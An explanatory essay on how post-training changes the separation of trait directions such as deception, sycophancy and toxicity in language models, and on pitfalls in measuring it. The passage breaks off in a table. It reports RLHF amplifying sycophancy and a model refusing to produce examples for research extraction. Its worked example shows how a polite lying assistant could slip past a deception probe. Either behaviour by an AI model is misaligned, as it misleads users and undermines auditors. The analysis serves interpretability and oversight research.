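# How post-training changes the separation of behavioral trait directions in language models

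## Trait directions and the three possible effects of post-training

A trait direction is a vector inside a language model that tracks one behavioral trait, such as deception, toxicity or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Researchers compute it from the model's activations, the numbers the network produces as it reads and writes text, and use it to detect the trait and to turn it up or down. Pretraining teaches a network to predict text, and post-training turns the result into an assistant. How post-training affects the trait directions is an open question. It might push the bad traits together onto one axis that runs from good assistant to villain, leave them where pretraining put them, or move some together and others apart.

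### The residual stream and the stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token the network keeps a list of numbers, a few thousand of them in a mid-sized model. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The residual stream, as Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, define it, is this running total at the output of each layer:

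$$h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l(h_{l-1})$$

Here $f_l$ is what layer $l$ computes, which also depends on earlier tokens that the formula omits. The list is a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions, and a trait direction is an arrow in that space. Since each layer adds its output to the list, an experimenter can also add an arrow and see how the text changes.

A base model is the network at the end of pretraining. It only continues documents, but doing so takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference while David secretly wants the same job. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them wants and knows. A base model can also serve as a crude assistant if the prompt looks like a transcript of one. Askell and colleagues (2021) did this by putting fourteen sample conversations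 before the user's question.

Post-training makes the assistant behavior permanent, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then uses comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a single score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a checker instead of preferences, such as a unit test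 for code or a known answer to a math problem.

People often call any chat model an "RLHF model", which is frequently wrong. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 went through six rounds of SFT and DPO with no online reinforcement learning; its reward model only filtered samples. The open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 used SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Several 2026 recipes train a set of specialist models and distill them into one; DeepSeek V4 used more than ten specialists. So a finding about "what RLHF does" may instead be about DPO, or about a mixture of methods whose effects nobody outside the lab can separate.

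### How to extract a direction for sycophancy

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the persona-vector method in 2025, and much of the later work uses or adapts it. The method begins with pairs of contrasting instructions, which in a chat model go into the system prompt, the text that sets the assistant's behavior before the user writes. One instruction in a pair asks for sycophancy, for example, and the other doesn't. Under each instruction in five such pairs, the model answers twenty questions that could elicit the trait, which gives a hundred answers on each side. In one typical question, which *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) borrows from Chen and colleagues, the user calls nine-to-five schedules outdated and asks whether the assistant agrees.

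Base models aren't trained to follow system prompts, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues rewrote the instructions as descriptions of a man called Alex. In the sycophantic version, Alex has "an almost pathological compulsion to please those around him", while in the other he "prides himself on intellectual honesty". They also turned the question into the start of a scenario for the model to continue, such as one where a friend wants to hear that his business idea is brilliant.

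Another language model then scores every answer from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. The trait score measures "excessive agreement, praise, and validation", and the coherence score does not measure whether the answer is true. In the version that *Estimating Tail Risks* follows, an answer enters the sycophantic set if it scores at least 50 on both, and the comparison set if it is coherent and scores below 50 on the trait. On the nine-to-five question, Llama-3.1-8B got the lowest trait score when it set out arguments on both sides, and the highest when it opened by assuring the user that many people shared his opinion. The answers are filtered because a model instructed to flatter sometimes fails to, and including those failures would dilute the sycophantic average.

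What remains is subtraction. For each retained answer, researchers average the residual stream at layer $l$ over all the tokens of the answer. They average again over each set and take the difference:

$$v_l = \bar h_l^{\,+} - \bar h_l^{\,-}$$

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token, and that these averaged (3, 1) for the sycophantic answers and (1, 1) for the others. The sycophancy direction would be the difference, (2, 0). Subtracting the averages cancels what the two sets have in common, such as topic and grammar, and leaves everything that differs. If the sycophantic answers also happen to be longer and warmer, the direction includes length and warmth too.

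The last step is a steering test. The experimenter adds a multiple of the vector to the residual stream while the model answers fresh questions,

$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + \alpha\, v_l,$$

and the judge scores the results. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 2.5 in steps of a half. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who had to compare models with very different activation sizes, scaled the push to the typical length of the activations at that layer. If sycophancy rises with $\alpha$, the direction has a causal grip on the behavior. That doesn't make it a pure sycophancy direction, since the same push may raise other things that nobody scored.

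The reference condition, meaning what gets subtracted, deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. In *Estimating Tail Risks*, the negative prompt asks for a helpful assistant. In *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of steering in short-answer writing and grading, it elicits the opposite trait. For flattery, the first method gives a vector from the ordinary assistant to the flatterer, while the second gives one from something like a blunt critic to the flatterer. If researchers subtract the ordinary assistant from every bad trait, some of the similarity between the resulting vectors comes from that shared term.

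Post-training can also prevent extraction. Zeng and colleagues tried to extract an "evil" direction from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, but the model refused to write any positive examples when the system prompt contained the word "evil", so there was nothing to average. Base models rarely have this problem, so some trait directions may be extractable before post-training but not after, which rules out comparing them.

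### Merging, inheritance and selective change

Deception, sycophancy and toxicity come apart easily in people. A con man can be charming, and an internet troll can mean every word. Pretraining text contains all these combinations, so a base model has material for telling the traits apart. The three hypotheses differ over what happens next to the angles between the directions:

| Pair of traits | Merging | Inheritance | Selective change |
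|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and toxicity | Closer | Unchanged | Closer, if training punishes both |
| Sycophancy and toxicity | Closer | Unchanged | Further apart, if training rewards agreement |
| Deception and sycophancy | Closer | Unchanged | Depends on how raters treat flattering falsehoods |

Post-training could merge trait directions because of its training signal. According to Lambert's *Lecture 13*, Anthropic's first assistant paper, in 2021, set "helpful, honest, and harmless" as the target. In RLHF, a reward model rates the quality of an answer with a single number, and the language model learns from that number. If a lie, an empty compliment and an insult all lower the same score, training could favor one internal quantity, roughly how much an answer differs from a good assistant's, over three separate ones. The directions for the bad traits would then come to share a large component.

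This is plausible but far from inevitable. A single score constrains what the model writes, and a network with three separate representations feeding into its output can score just as well. The actual training signals are also less unified than the slogan. Anthropic's 2022 RLHF paper optimized for helpfulness and harmlessness and largely left honesty aside, because Anthropic expected other techniques to serve honesty better. Llama 2 had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Unit tests, which also serve as a training signal, don't measure politeness.

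Under the merging hypothesis, post-training increases the component that trait directions share. Finding a shared component in a post-trained model doesn't support this without a comparison to the base model, which could already have one. Villains in fiction tend to lie and insult people, so a base model could have learned a villain direction that links these traits.

The idea of inheritance draws on the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which pretraining gives the network a repertoire of characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The forum edition of the post, *the persona selection model*, describes this in Bayesian terms. Pretraining supplies a distribution over possible Assistants, some of them rude or manipulative. Each training example counts as evidence, raising the probability of characters who would have given that answer and lowering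 the probability of those who wouldn't. If post-training does only this, the network's representation of lying need not move for the Assistant to lie less often.

A standard result about RLHF points the same way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the idealized solution of the training objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

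After RLHF, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is its probability under the base model multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward $r$. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward changes them. The formula implies that RLHF only reweights answers the base model could already give. But it describes only outputs, and a network might produce the reweighted outputs with quite different internals. Marks and colleagues also make no claim about angles between trait directions, so the prediction that these angles don't change is an extrapolation from their view.

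They also concede that some representations in post-trained models are new, and that interpretability tools may be better at finding those from pretraining, which would make their theory look better supported than it is. They don't rule out new abilities either, since no character in the pretraining data knows Anthropic's syntax for calling tools.

Readers raised harder objections in the LessWrong comments on *the persona selection model*. One objection was about emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data such as insecure code produces broadly bad behavior. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence for their theory because someone who plants vulnerabilities is probably malicious. The commenter replied that the theory would have fitted the opposite result equally well, since most insecure code comes from well-meaning amateurs. A reply defending the post said that the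 training examples looked egregious rather than amateurish. Either way, the objection is a bigger problem for the general theory than for inheritance as defined here, because inheritance predicts unchanged angles, and that prediction could turn out to be false. Another commenter expected large-scale reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant until it no longer resembled any pretraining character. If so, inheritance might hold for lightly trained chat models but fail for newer ones, where reinforcement learning makes up much more of the training.

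Selective change starts from the observation that post-training doesn't treat all bad traits alike. Shapira and colleagues derive from the formula above exactly when a behavior becomes more common. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The change in its frequency on a given prompt is

$$\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(g,\; e^{\beta r}\right),$$

so everything depends on whether the answers that show the behavior tend to earn more reward than those that don't. Take some invented numbers. A base model endorses a user's false belief 40% of the time, raters like agreement, and the reward is 1 for endorsing the belief and 0 for correcting it. With $\beta = 1$ the rate of endorsement rises to about 64%. Now let 5% of answers to some other prompt contain an insult, and let an insult cost 2 points of reward. The same training cuts that rate to about 0.7%.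 Where the base model is already certain what to answer, neither rate moves much.

None of this establishes that any angle changes. Sycophancy can become more common and toxicity rarer while both directions stay where pretraining left them, as inheritance predicts. Predicting a change in angles requires the further assumption that traits rewarded together come to share more of their representation, and that traits training treats in opposite ways come to share less. The sycophancy and toxicity directions would then separate, because training encourages agreement in the Assistant and discourages insults. The hypothesis that makes this prediction is also the easiest of the three to fit after the fact, since almost any mixed pattern of angles counts in its favor. Results support it only if researchers predicted in advance which pairs would move, and why.

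### What a shared axis would do to a deception detector

Anthropic builds probes, simple classifiers that read activations, for traits such as deception and monitors them in audits before it releases a model, according to Marks and colleagues. What such a probe picks up depends on which hypothesis is right. Suppose the direction it uses has two parts, $v = s + u$, where $s$ is the component that all bad traits share and $u$ is specific to deception. The reading on an activation $h$ is then

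$$h \cdot v = h \cdot s + h \cdot u.$$

A model playing a foul-mouthed but truthful pirate might score +3 on the shared part and 0 on the specific part, while a courteous assistant that is lying to its user might score −3 and +2. The probe adds the two parts, giving the pirate 3 and the liar −1. It therefore flags the truthful pirate and misses the polite liar, which is the case an auditor most wants to catch. This happens because the probe mostly measures distance from the assistant's usual manner, which is close to what *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) set out to measure.

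If post-training enlarges $s$, this problem gets worse with each round of post-training, and the probe needs either training examples of polite lies or some way to remove the shared part. If the angles are inherited from the base model, an auditor can check for the problem there, where examples of human deception are plentiful and refusals don't interfere.

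## How separation between trait directions is measured

Merging, inheritance and selective change are all claims about how close trait directions are to one another before and after post-training. Researchers have at least five ways to measure closeness, and these can give different results for the same model. All five are also affected by factors unrelated to the traits. Noise is the worst of these. If the base model's directions are noisy and the post-trained model's are clean, the traits can seem to merge even though their directions haven't moved.

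### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of closeness between two trait directions $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine between two trait directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths, so a trait that barely moves the activations can have a cosine of 1 with a trait that moves them a lot.

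Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Their cosine averages 0, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. At $d = 4{,}096$ the standard deviation is 0.016, so even a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from the average. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026), a study of directions for mathematical concepts, gives ±0.017 and ±0.014 for two models of other widths.

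Random vectors are the wrong baseline for trait directions, because directions computed from real text are more similar to each other than random vectors are. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, extracted directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, from a thousand stories on each side. Random sets of these directions had an average cosine of about 0.07. The direction for warmth versus coldness had a median cosine of 0.16 with the others, and 0.94 with its nearest neighbor, empathy versus indifference. A cosine of 0.16 between deception and toxicity would therefore be ordinary for trait directions, even though it would be ten standard deviations above the average for random vectors.

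The sign of a cosine also depends on which end of each contrast the researcher counts as positive. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) gives the cosines among seven trait directions in several models. Honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (accepting correction) tended to have positive cosines with one another and negative ones with sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. This pattern, which looks like a good-to-bad axis, was strongest in Gemma and weakest in Qwen.

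Some researchers also center their directions. Gangloff subtracts the average over all concepts from each concept's mean activation, which removes a large component that the directions would share if he computed them all against one baseline text. This can distort a test of the merging hypothesis, which is about whether trait directions share a component. If three bad traits have directions that are equally long and equally far apart, centering them on their own average makes every pairwise cosine −0.5, whatever it was before. Centering is safe only over a broad set of concepts, and the set must be the same for both models.

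### The share of variance on one axis

With more than two traits, a single number can summarize how far they line up. Scale the $k$ trait directions to length 1 and find the axis that accounts for as much of their total squared length as possible. If every pair has the same positive cosine $c$, the table of cosines has ones on its diagonal and $c$ everywhere else. Its largest eigenvalue is $1+(k-1)c$ and its eigenvalues sum to $k$, so the share on the first axis is

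$$\frac{1+(k-1)c}{k}.$$

Three traits give a share of 47% at $c = 0.2$ and 73% at $c = 0.6$. With three traits, the share can't fall below a third, even if the directions are at right angles. Seven traits at $c = 0.2$ give only 31%, so shares from studies with different numbers of traits aren't comparable. Reversing the sign of a direction leaves the share unchanged, which is an advantage over averaging the cosines. Standard principal component analysis subtracts the mean first, which here would discard much of the shared component before it could be measured.

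The share also doesn't show which traits moved. Suppose deception and toxicity have a cosine of 0.6 and sycophancy is at right angles to both. The first axis then holds 53%, the same as if all three pairs had a cosine of 0.3. Selective change might produce the first arrangement, while the second is a mild general merger, and readers can't distinguish them from the share alone.

The size of the first axis also doesn't show what the axis represents. Scherbakov and colleagues found that it accounted for 23–25% of the variation among their 1,036 directions in each of three models, and they interpret it as valence, roughly good versus bad. As an outside check, they computed a direction from one-star to five-star Amazon reviews. It had a cosine of about 0.3 with the average of all the concept directions, which closely tracks the first axis. An axis shared by several bad traits may therefore reflect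 general unpleasantness more than a difference between assistants and villains.

### Transfer between probes

Another approach is to train a probe on one trait and test it on another, such as training on plain lies and testing on flattery. The probe scores each example by $w \cdot h$, where $w$ is its list of weights. The transfer AUROC is the probability that a random example with the second trait scores higher than a random example without it. An auditor can use this to estimate how well the probe detects a trait it wasn't trained on.

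An AUROC of 0.5 means the probe's ranking is no better than chance, and a lower value means the ranking is partly reversed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on conversations in which the user had asked for dishonest statements, so a true statement counted as the violation. Its AUROC on ordinary true and false statements was about 0.28. The probe's direction is related to the one for ordinary truth but has the opposite sign, so this value doesn't indicate more separation than 0.5 would.

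High transfer is weaker evidence of a common direction than it seems, because quite different directions can sort the same examples well. When Scherbakov and colleagues used only eight stories per side, their directions still sorted unseen stories with a median AUROC of 0.81–0.93, though two directions for the same concept, extracted from different stories, had a cosine of only 0.39–0.47. AUROC also depends only on ranking. In an artificial case in Varshney's *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026), shifting all the scores by the same amount left AUROC unchanged but lowered accuracy at the old threshold from 0.735 to 0.550. A deception probe from the base model could therefore keep its AUROC after post-training and still be nearly useless at the threshold its developers had set.

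Poor transfer is also inconclusive. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on one kind of falsehood mostly failed on sycophantic lies, but a probe trained on all kinds together did well on each. A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the feature those lies share with others.

Ying and colleagues also ran into a puzzle about cosines. Probes for truth by definition and for facts about the world had an ordinary cosine near zero, although one transferred to the other with an AUROC of 0.99. Their explanation is that activations vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. A probe's weights on the remaining thousands hardly affect its scores, but they count in full toward the cosine. The remedy is Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

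$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Two probes in two dimensions with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. If the data have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, the Mahalanobis cosine is +0.83, because the data vary much less along the dimension on which the probes disagree.

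Across pairs of datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, the Mahalanobis cosine predicted transfer AUROC with an $R^2$ of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, $R^2$ was 0.957–0.999 for the Mahalanobis cosine and 0.012–0.553 for the ordinary cosine. The Mahalanobis cosine predicts transfer well because it is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B separates the classes in the test set almost perfectly and probe A's scores track B's, A will separate them well too. The Mahalanobis cosine therefore explains a transfer result and shouldn't count as independent evidence for it.

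It also has two weaknesses for comparing a base model with its post-trained version. $\Sigma$ differs between the models, so the value can change even if both sets of weights stay the same. The weights also depend on regularization, the penalty that keeps them small during training. Ying and colleagues report that sycophantic lying moves away from other falsehood after post-training, but in their two Qwen pairs the shift appeared only with a much stronger penalty than in their main analysis.

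### Side effects of steering

Steering tests closeness through behavior. If deception and toxicity share a direction, pushing a model toward deception should also make it more toxic. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, did this for 67 behaviors in three post-trained models. They pushed along the direction for behavior $i$ at five strengths, and a judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviors from 1 to 4. For each prompt $p$ they fitted a line through the scores for behavior $j$. Its slope $\hat\beta_{ijp}$ is the change in the score per unit of steering, and the average over $P$ prompts is the cross-effect:

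$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} \hat\beta_{ijp}$$

Side effects appeared in 33–50% of the tested pairs. A typical side effect moved a score by 0.20–0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for steering in random directions. Cosine similarity predicted side effects poorly, explaining at most 19% of their variation, and the best of several modified versions explained 23%. This is partly because the cosine between two traits is the same whichever one is steered, while the side effects can differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with clear effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs.

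Directions at nearly right angles can have the same effect on behavior. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) extracted directions for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference from a Qwen 3.5 model acting as an agent. No two had a cosine similarity above 0.086, yet steering with any of the five, including deference, made the agent less likely to ask its user for help. Yap concludes that the model has one agency axis rather than five traits.

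The conclusion is less certain than the numbers make it look. Yap counted a run as autonomous if the agent asked the user no questions, so an agent that steering had broken, and that used no tools, also counted as autonomous. The persistence and risk directions mostly suppressed activity. Yap responds that a separate count of tool use rose under all five directions, which partly addresses this concern. Most of the directions also came from different layers, and Yap concedes that a cosine between directions from different layers is hard to interpret.

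Testing the merging hypothesis requires checking what a common side effect consists of. One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in Ong and colleagues' side effects, but it ran from elaborate answers to terse ones and had little to do with morality, so it is not strong evidence for a master axis. Side effects also depend on the extraction method. *SteeringSafety* (2025) describes two methods for steering Llama-3.1-8B away from one kind of hallucination. One also improved the model on a second kind, while the other made it worse. A comparison of base and post-trained models therefore has to use one method throughout.

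### How noise can imitate a merger

Researchers estimate a trait direction from a limited number of answers, so what they get is the true direction plus an error: $\hat a = a + e_a$ and $\hat b = b + e_b$. If the errors are random and independent, then in thousands of dimensions they are nearly at right angles to each other and to the true directions. The product $\hat a \cdot \hat b$ therefore stays close to $a \cdot b$. The lengths do not stay the same, because each error adds to them:

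$$\cos(\hat a,\hat b) \approx \frac{a \cdot b}{\sqrt{\|a\|^2+\|e_a\|^2}\,\sqrt{\|b\|^2+\|e_b\|^2}}$$

So noise pulls every cosine toward zero. To find out by how much, split the answers into two independent halves, extract the same trait from each, and take the cosine between the results. Only the true direction is common to both, so this split-half cosine is

$$r_a \approx \frac{\|a\|^2}{\|a\|^2+\|e_a\|^2}.$$

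Putting this into the previous formula gives

$$\text{observed cosine} \approx \text{true cosine} \times \sqrt{r_a\, r_b}.$$

Suppose that post-training changes nothing, and that the directions for any two of three traits have a true cosine of 0.6 in both the base and post-trained models. The base model plays its characters inconsistently, so the directions measured from it are noisy.

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
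|---|---|---|
| True cosine | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Split-half cosine, $r$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Observed cosine | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Observed share on the first axis | 53% | 69% |

Anyone who looked only at the observed cosines would report a substantial merger. All of it is noise.

The table's values were calculated as if the observed cosines also came from half the data. Directions computed from all the answers are less noisy. The standard correction, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies to repeated tests of language models, raises $r$ to $2r/(1+r)$, so 0.5 becomes 0.67 and 0.9 becomes 0.95. The observed cosines would then be 0.40 and 0.57, and the directions would still appear to move considerably closer together even though their true separation had not changed.

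Are gaps in $r$ this large realistic? Varshney gives a formula for the split-half cosine of a difference between two averages:

$$r \approx \frac{1}{1+4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers on each side, and $\rho$ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the answers around their own average. With the hundred answers per side that the persona-vector method starts from, $r = 0.5$ corresponds to averages 0.2 standard deviations apart per dimension, and $r = 0.9$ corresponds to averages 0.6 apart. A base model that holds a character a third as firmly as its post-trained version would be enough to produce this difference in $r$. Filtering can also create a gap, since an $r$ of 0.9 drops to 0.69 if a judge throws out three quarters of the base model's answers.

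Measurements by Scherbakov and colleagues match the formula. Two directions, each computed from eight stories per side, had a cosine of roughly 0.43. For sixteen times as many stories, the formula predicts a cosine of 0.92, and they measured 0.91–0.93. Some contrasts need less data. Varshney compared harmful requests with harmless ones in a small Qwen model, where the averages were 0.84–1.56 standard deviations apart per dimension, and directions computed from separate halves of the data had a cosine of at least 0.978. But harmful and harmless requests differ in topic, and a difference in manner, such as flattery, is probably subtler.

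The correction is to divide each observed cosine by $\sqrt{r_a r_b}$, with $r$ measured separately in each model. Varshney argues that $r$ must also be measured separately when comparing a model with a compressed copy of itself. The refusal direction in a 4-bit copy had a cosine of 0.965 with the original. Directions estimated from two halves of the data within the 4-bit copy had a cosine of 0.980, with a spread of about 0.005, so noise alone didn't explain the gap and the direction had moved. An earlier paper reported a cosine of 0.996 for such a comparison but didn't give the number of prompts, and Varshney objects that nobody can tell whether that is high or low. The correction is also of little use when $r$ is very small, because dividing by a small and uncertain number can give almost any result.

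The correction also depends on the errors being independent. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) states that a similar correction requires errors that average zero and are uncorrelated with the signals and with one another. The errors in two trait directions can easily be correlated. Suppose a researcher subtracts the same set of ordinary answers from both the deceptive set and the toxic set, and all three sets are equally large and equally noisy. The error in the ordinary answers then enters both directions with the same sign, so the two directions would have a cosine of about 0.5 even if there were no real signal.

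*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports on emotion directions in a speech model, derived from recordings of ten speakers. Roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotions disappeared when each direction came from different speakers. Even then, anger from one half of the speakers was only slightly closer to anger from the other half (cosine 0.65) than to surprise (0.60).

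Independent errors make the traits in a noisy model look further apart than they are, while shared errors make them look closer. A researcher who hasn't checked the errors can't tell whether the measured separation is too large or too small. Scherbakov and colleagues compute one concept's direction from half of the stories and its neighbor's from the other half, so that sampling errors can't inflate the cosine between them. A study of trait directions would also need to split the ordinary answers.

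### One trait in two models, or two traits in one

The three hypotheses concern whether the separation between two trait directions, such as deception and toxicity, differs between the base model and the post-trained one. This is easy to confuse with whether a single trait, such as deception, has the same direction in both models, which is what much of the published evidence is about.

A rotation shows why they differ. If post-training turned the whole activation space by a rotation $R$, every trait direction would move, but the angles between them would not:

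$$(Ra)\cdot(Rb) = a \cdot b$$

If two trait directions in a two-dimensional space have a cosine of 0.6 and both rotate a quarter turn the same way, each has a cosine of 0 with its old direction, but the cosine between them is still 0.6. The cosine between two traits can also change a lot when each direction changes only a little. For example, two traits might start 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, and each keep a cosine of 0.95 with its old direction. This allows each to move by about 18 degrees. If they move directly toward each other, their cosine rises to 0.92, and if they move directly apart, it falls to −0.11.

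Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that early persona vectors have a cosine of about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. This measures how far each trait direction has moved, but not whether the directions have moved apart. Measuring that requires a table of the cosines between trait directions within each model. Two such tables can be compared even if the models share no coordinates. Scherbakov and colleagues compared tables from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. For a typical concept, the ranking of its 1,035 cosines was nearly the same across models, with a rank correlation of 0.987. All three models were given the same stories, which must account for some of the agreement.

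Does post-training in fact rotate anything? He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, looked for an answer in the weights. Singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as $W = U \Sigma V^\top$, where $V$ and $U$ hold paired directions on the two sides of the matrix and $\Sigma$ (not the covariance matrix from before) holds the strength of each pairing. Comparing base and post-trained models, He and Cao found that

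$$W_{\text{post}} \approx \alpha\,(UQ)\,\Sigma\,(VQ)^\top.$$

The strengths all scale by nearly the same factor $\alpha$, and the directions on both sides undergo the same rotation $Q$. In a test of this, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct solved 85.1% of a set of school math problems unmodified and 85.6% with the base model's strengths, suitably scaled. It solved none when the rotation was undone on one side of the attention matrices, and 84.5% when the matching rotation was restored.

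He and Cao fit a separate $Q$ to every matrix, so $Q$ is not the rotation $R$ that preserves all angles. For the residual stream to rotate as a whole, the token embeddings and every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream would have to turn by the same rotation. Another possible, more mundane explanation for the matching rotations is that any small change to a matrix mixes singular vectors whose singular values are nearly equal, and mixes the left and right ones in almost the same way.

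He and Cao link their finding to activations only through a check with centered kernel alignment, which measures the overall similarity between two sets of activations. Rotation doesn't affect this measure, and the directions of greatest variance dominate it, so it could miss a change in the angle between two traits. Their finding fits the view that post-training reuses what pretraining built, but it doesn't show that post-training preserves the angles between traits.

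### When every cosine shifts at once

Post-training can also change the overall shape of the activations, which affects all cosines, even between unrelated concepts. The random baseline of $1/\sqrt{d}$ assumes that directions spread evenly over all $d$ dimensions. If they follow the data and the data effectively occupy 100 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosines is about 0.1 instead of 0.016. Squeezing the activations into fewer dimensions therefore spreads cosines farther from zero, both positive and negative. If the concept directions also point the same way along a dominant axis, their cosines all rise.

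Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, measured this shape through the stages of training. Let $p_i$ be the share of the activations' variance on the $i$-th principal axis. The effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

The effective rank is 4 when four axes have equal shares, and about 1.2 when one axis holds 97% and the other three hold 1% each. In Tülu-3.1-8B, a post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR.

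If the same holds for the activations used to compute trait directions, SFT and DPO would tend to lower the cosines between those directions generally and RLVR would tend to raise them, even without any training signal about lying or flattery. A study comparing a base model with a DPO model might then find separation, and one comparing the DPO model with its RLVR successor might find merging, though neither result would involve the traits themselves. It is far from certain that the same holds, because Li and colleagues measured the last token of ordinary web text at the last layer, whereas persona vectors average over whole answers and usually come from the middle of the network. He and Cao's result doesn't help settle this. They found that post-training, including reinforcement learning, leaves the relative strengths within the weight matrices almost unchanged, so the shape of the activations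 evidently can't be inferred from the weights.

The choice of layer also complicates comparisons, because the best layer for reading a trait varies between models. Scherbakov and colleagues got the clearest token-by-token readings at layer 23 of 36 in Qwen3-8B but at layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Ying and colleagues found the same best layer in the base and chat versions of every pair for which they tuned it, but the base models' probes got worse more sharply in the late layers. A comparison at a late layer would therefore put the base model at a disadvantage. They chose the layer by how well probes transferred among ordinary kinds of truth, not by the result on sycophancy. Moskvoretskii and colleagues fixed the layer for each model and trait in advance, which is also defensible. Choosing whichever layer shows the largest difference is risky, and plotting the results for all layers would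 reveal that choice.

The best safeguard against global shifts is a control group of unrelated concepts. The researcher extracts directions for, say, formality, optimism and careful checking, with the same method and the same number of answers as for the bad traits, and corrects every cosine for noise. The quantity of interest is then how much more the trait pairs changed than the control pairs:

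$$\Delta = \left(c^{\,\text{traits}}_{\text{post}} - c^{\,\text{traits}}_{\text{base}}\right) - \left(c^{\,\text{controls}}_{\text{post}} - c^{\,\text{controls}}_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Suppose the average cosine among deception, sycophancy and toxicity rises from 0.40 to 0.55, while the average among the controls rises from 0.05 to 0.20. Both rise by 0.15, so $\Delta$ is zero, and the apparent merger reflects a change across the whole space. If the controls stay at 0.05, $\Delta$ is 0.15 and the change is specific to the bad traits. Some of the controls should be unpleasant without being immoral, such as illness or bad weather. If those move toward one another as much as the bad traits do, the model's general representation of good and bad has strengthened, and the change may be unrelated to the assistant.

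## How prompts, texts and choice of checkpoint can create a false difference

A base model and its post-trained version usually receive different prompts and write different answers, and some "base" models have already had assistant training. Any of these differences can change the cosine between the deception and toxicity directions, even if post-training changed neither direction. Correcting for noise, fixing the layer in advance and measuring unrelated concepts do not remove these differences.

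### Prompt format

During post-training, a model learns to use a chat template, which marks each speaker with special tokens. Every stage of post-training relies on this template, according to Lambert, but base models often can't handle it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base write gibberish, so it gave the base model plain questions and the post-trained model chat-formatted ones. The rate for the word "philosophy" on introspective prompts was below 9% in the base model and 34% in the post-trained model. The paper acknowledges that this gap combines the effects of post-training and the template.

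Maczan (*As a Language Model*, 2026) separated the two effects in eight pairs of base and post-trained models. The prompts invited the models to talk about themselves, and a judge model recorded how often they added a disclaimer ("I'm just an AI") or claimed an inner life ("I feel").

| | Base model, plain text | Post-trained model, plain text | Post-trained model, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
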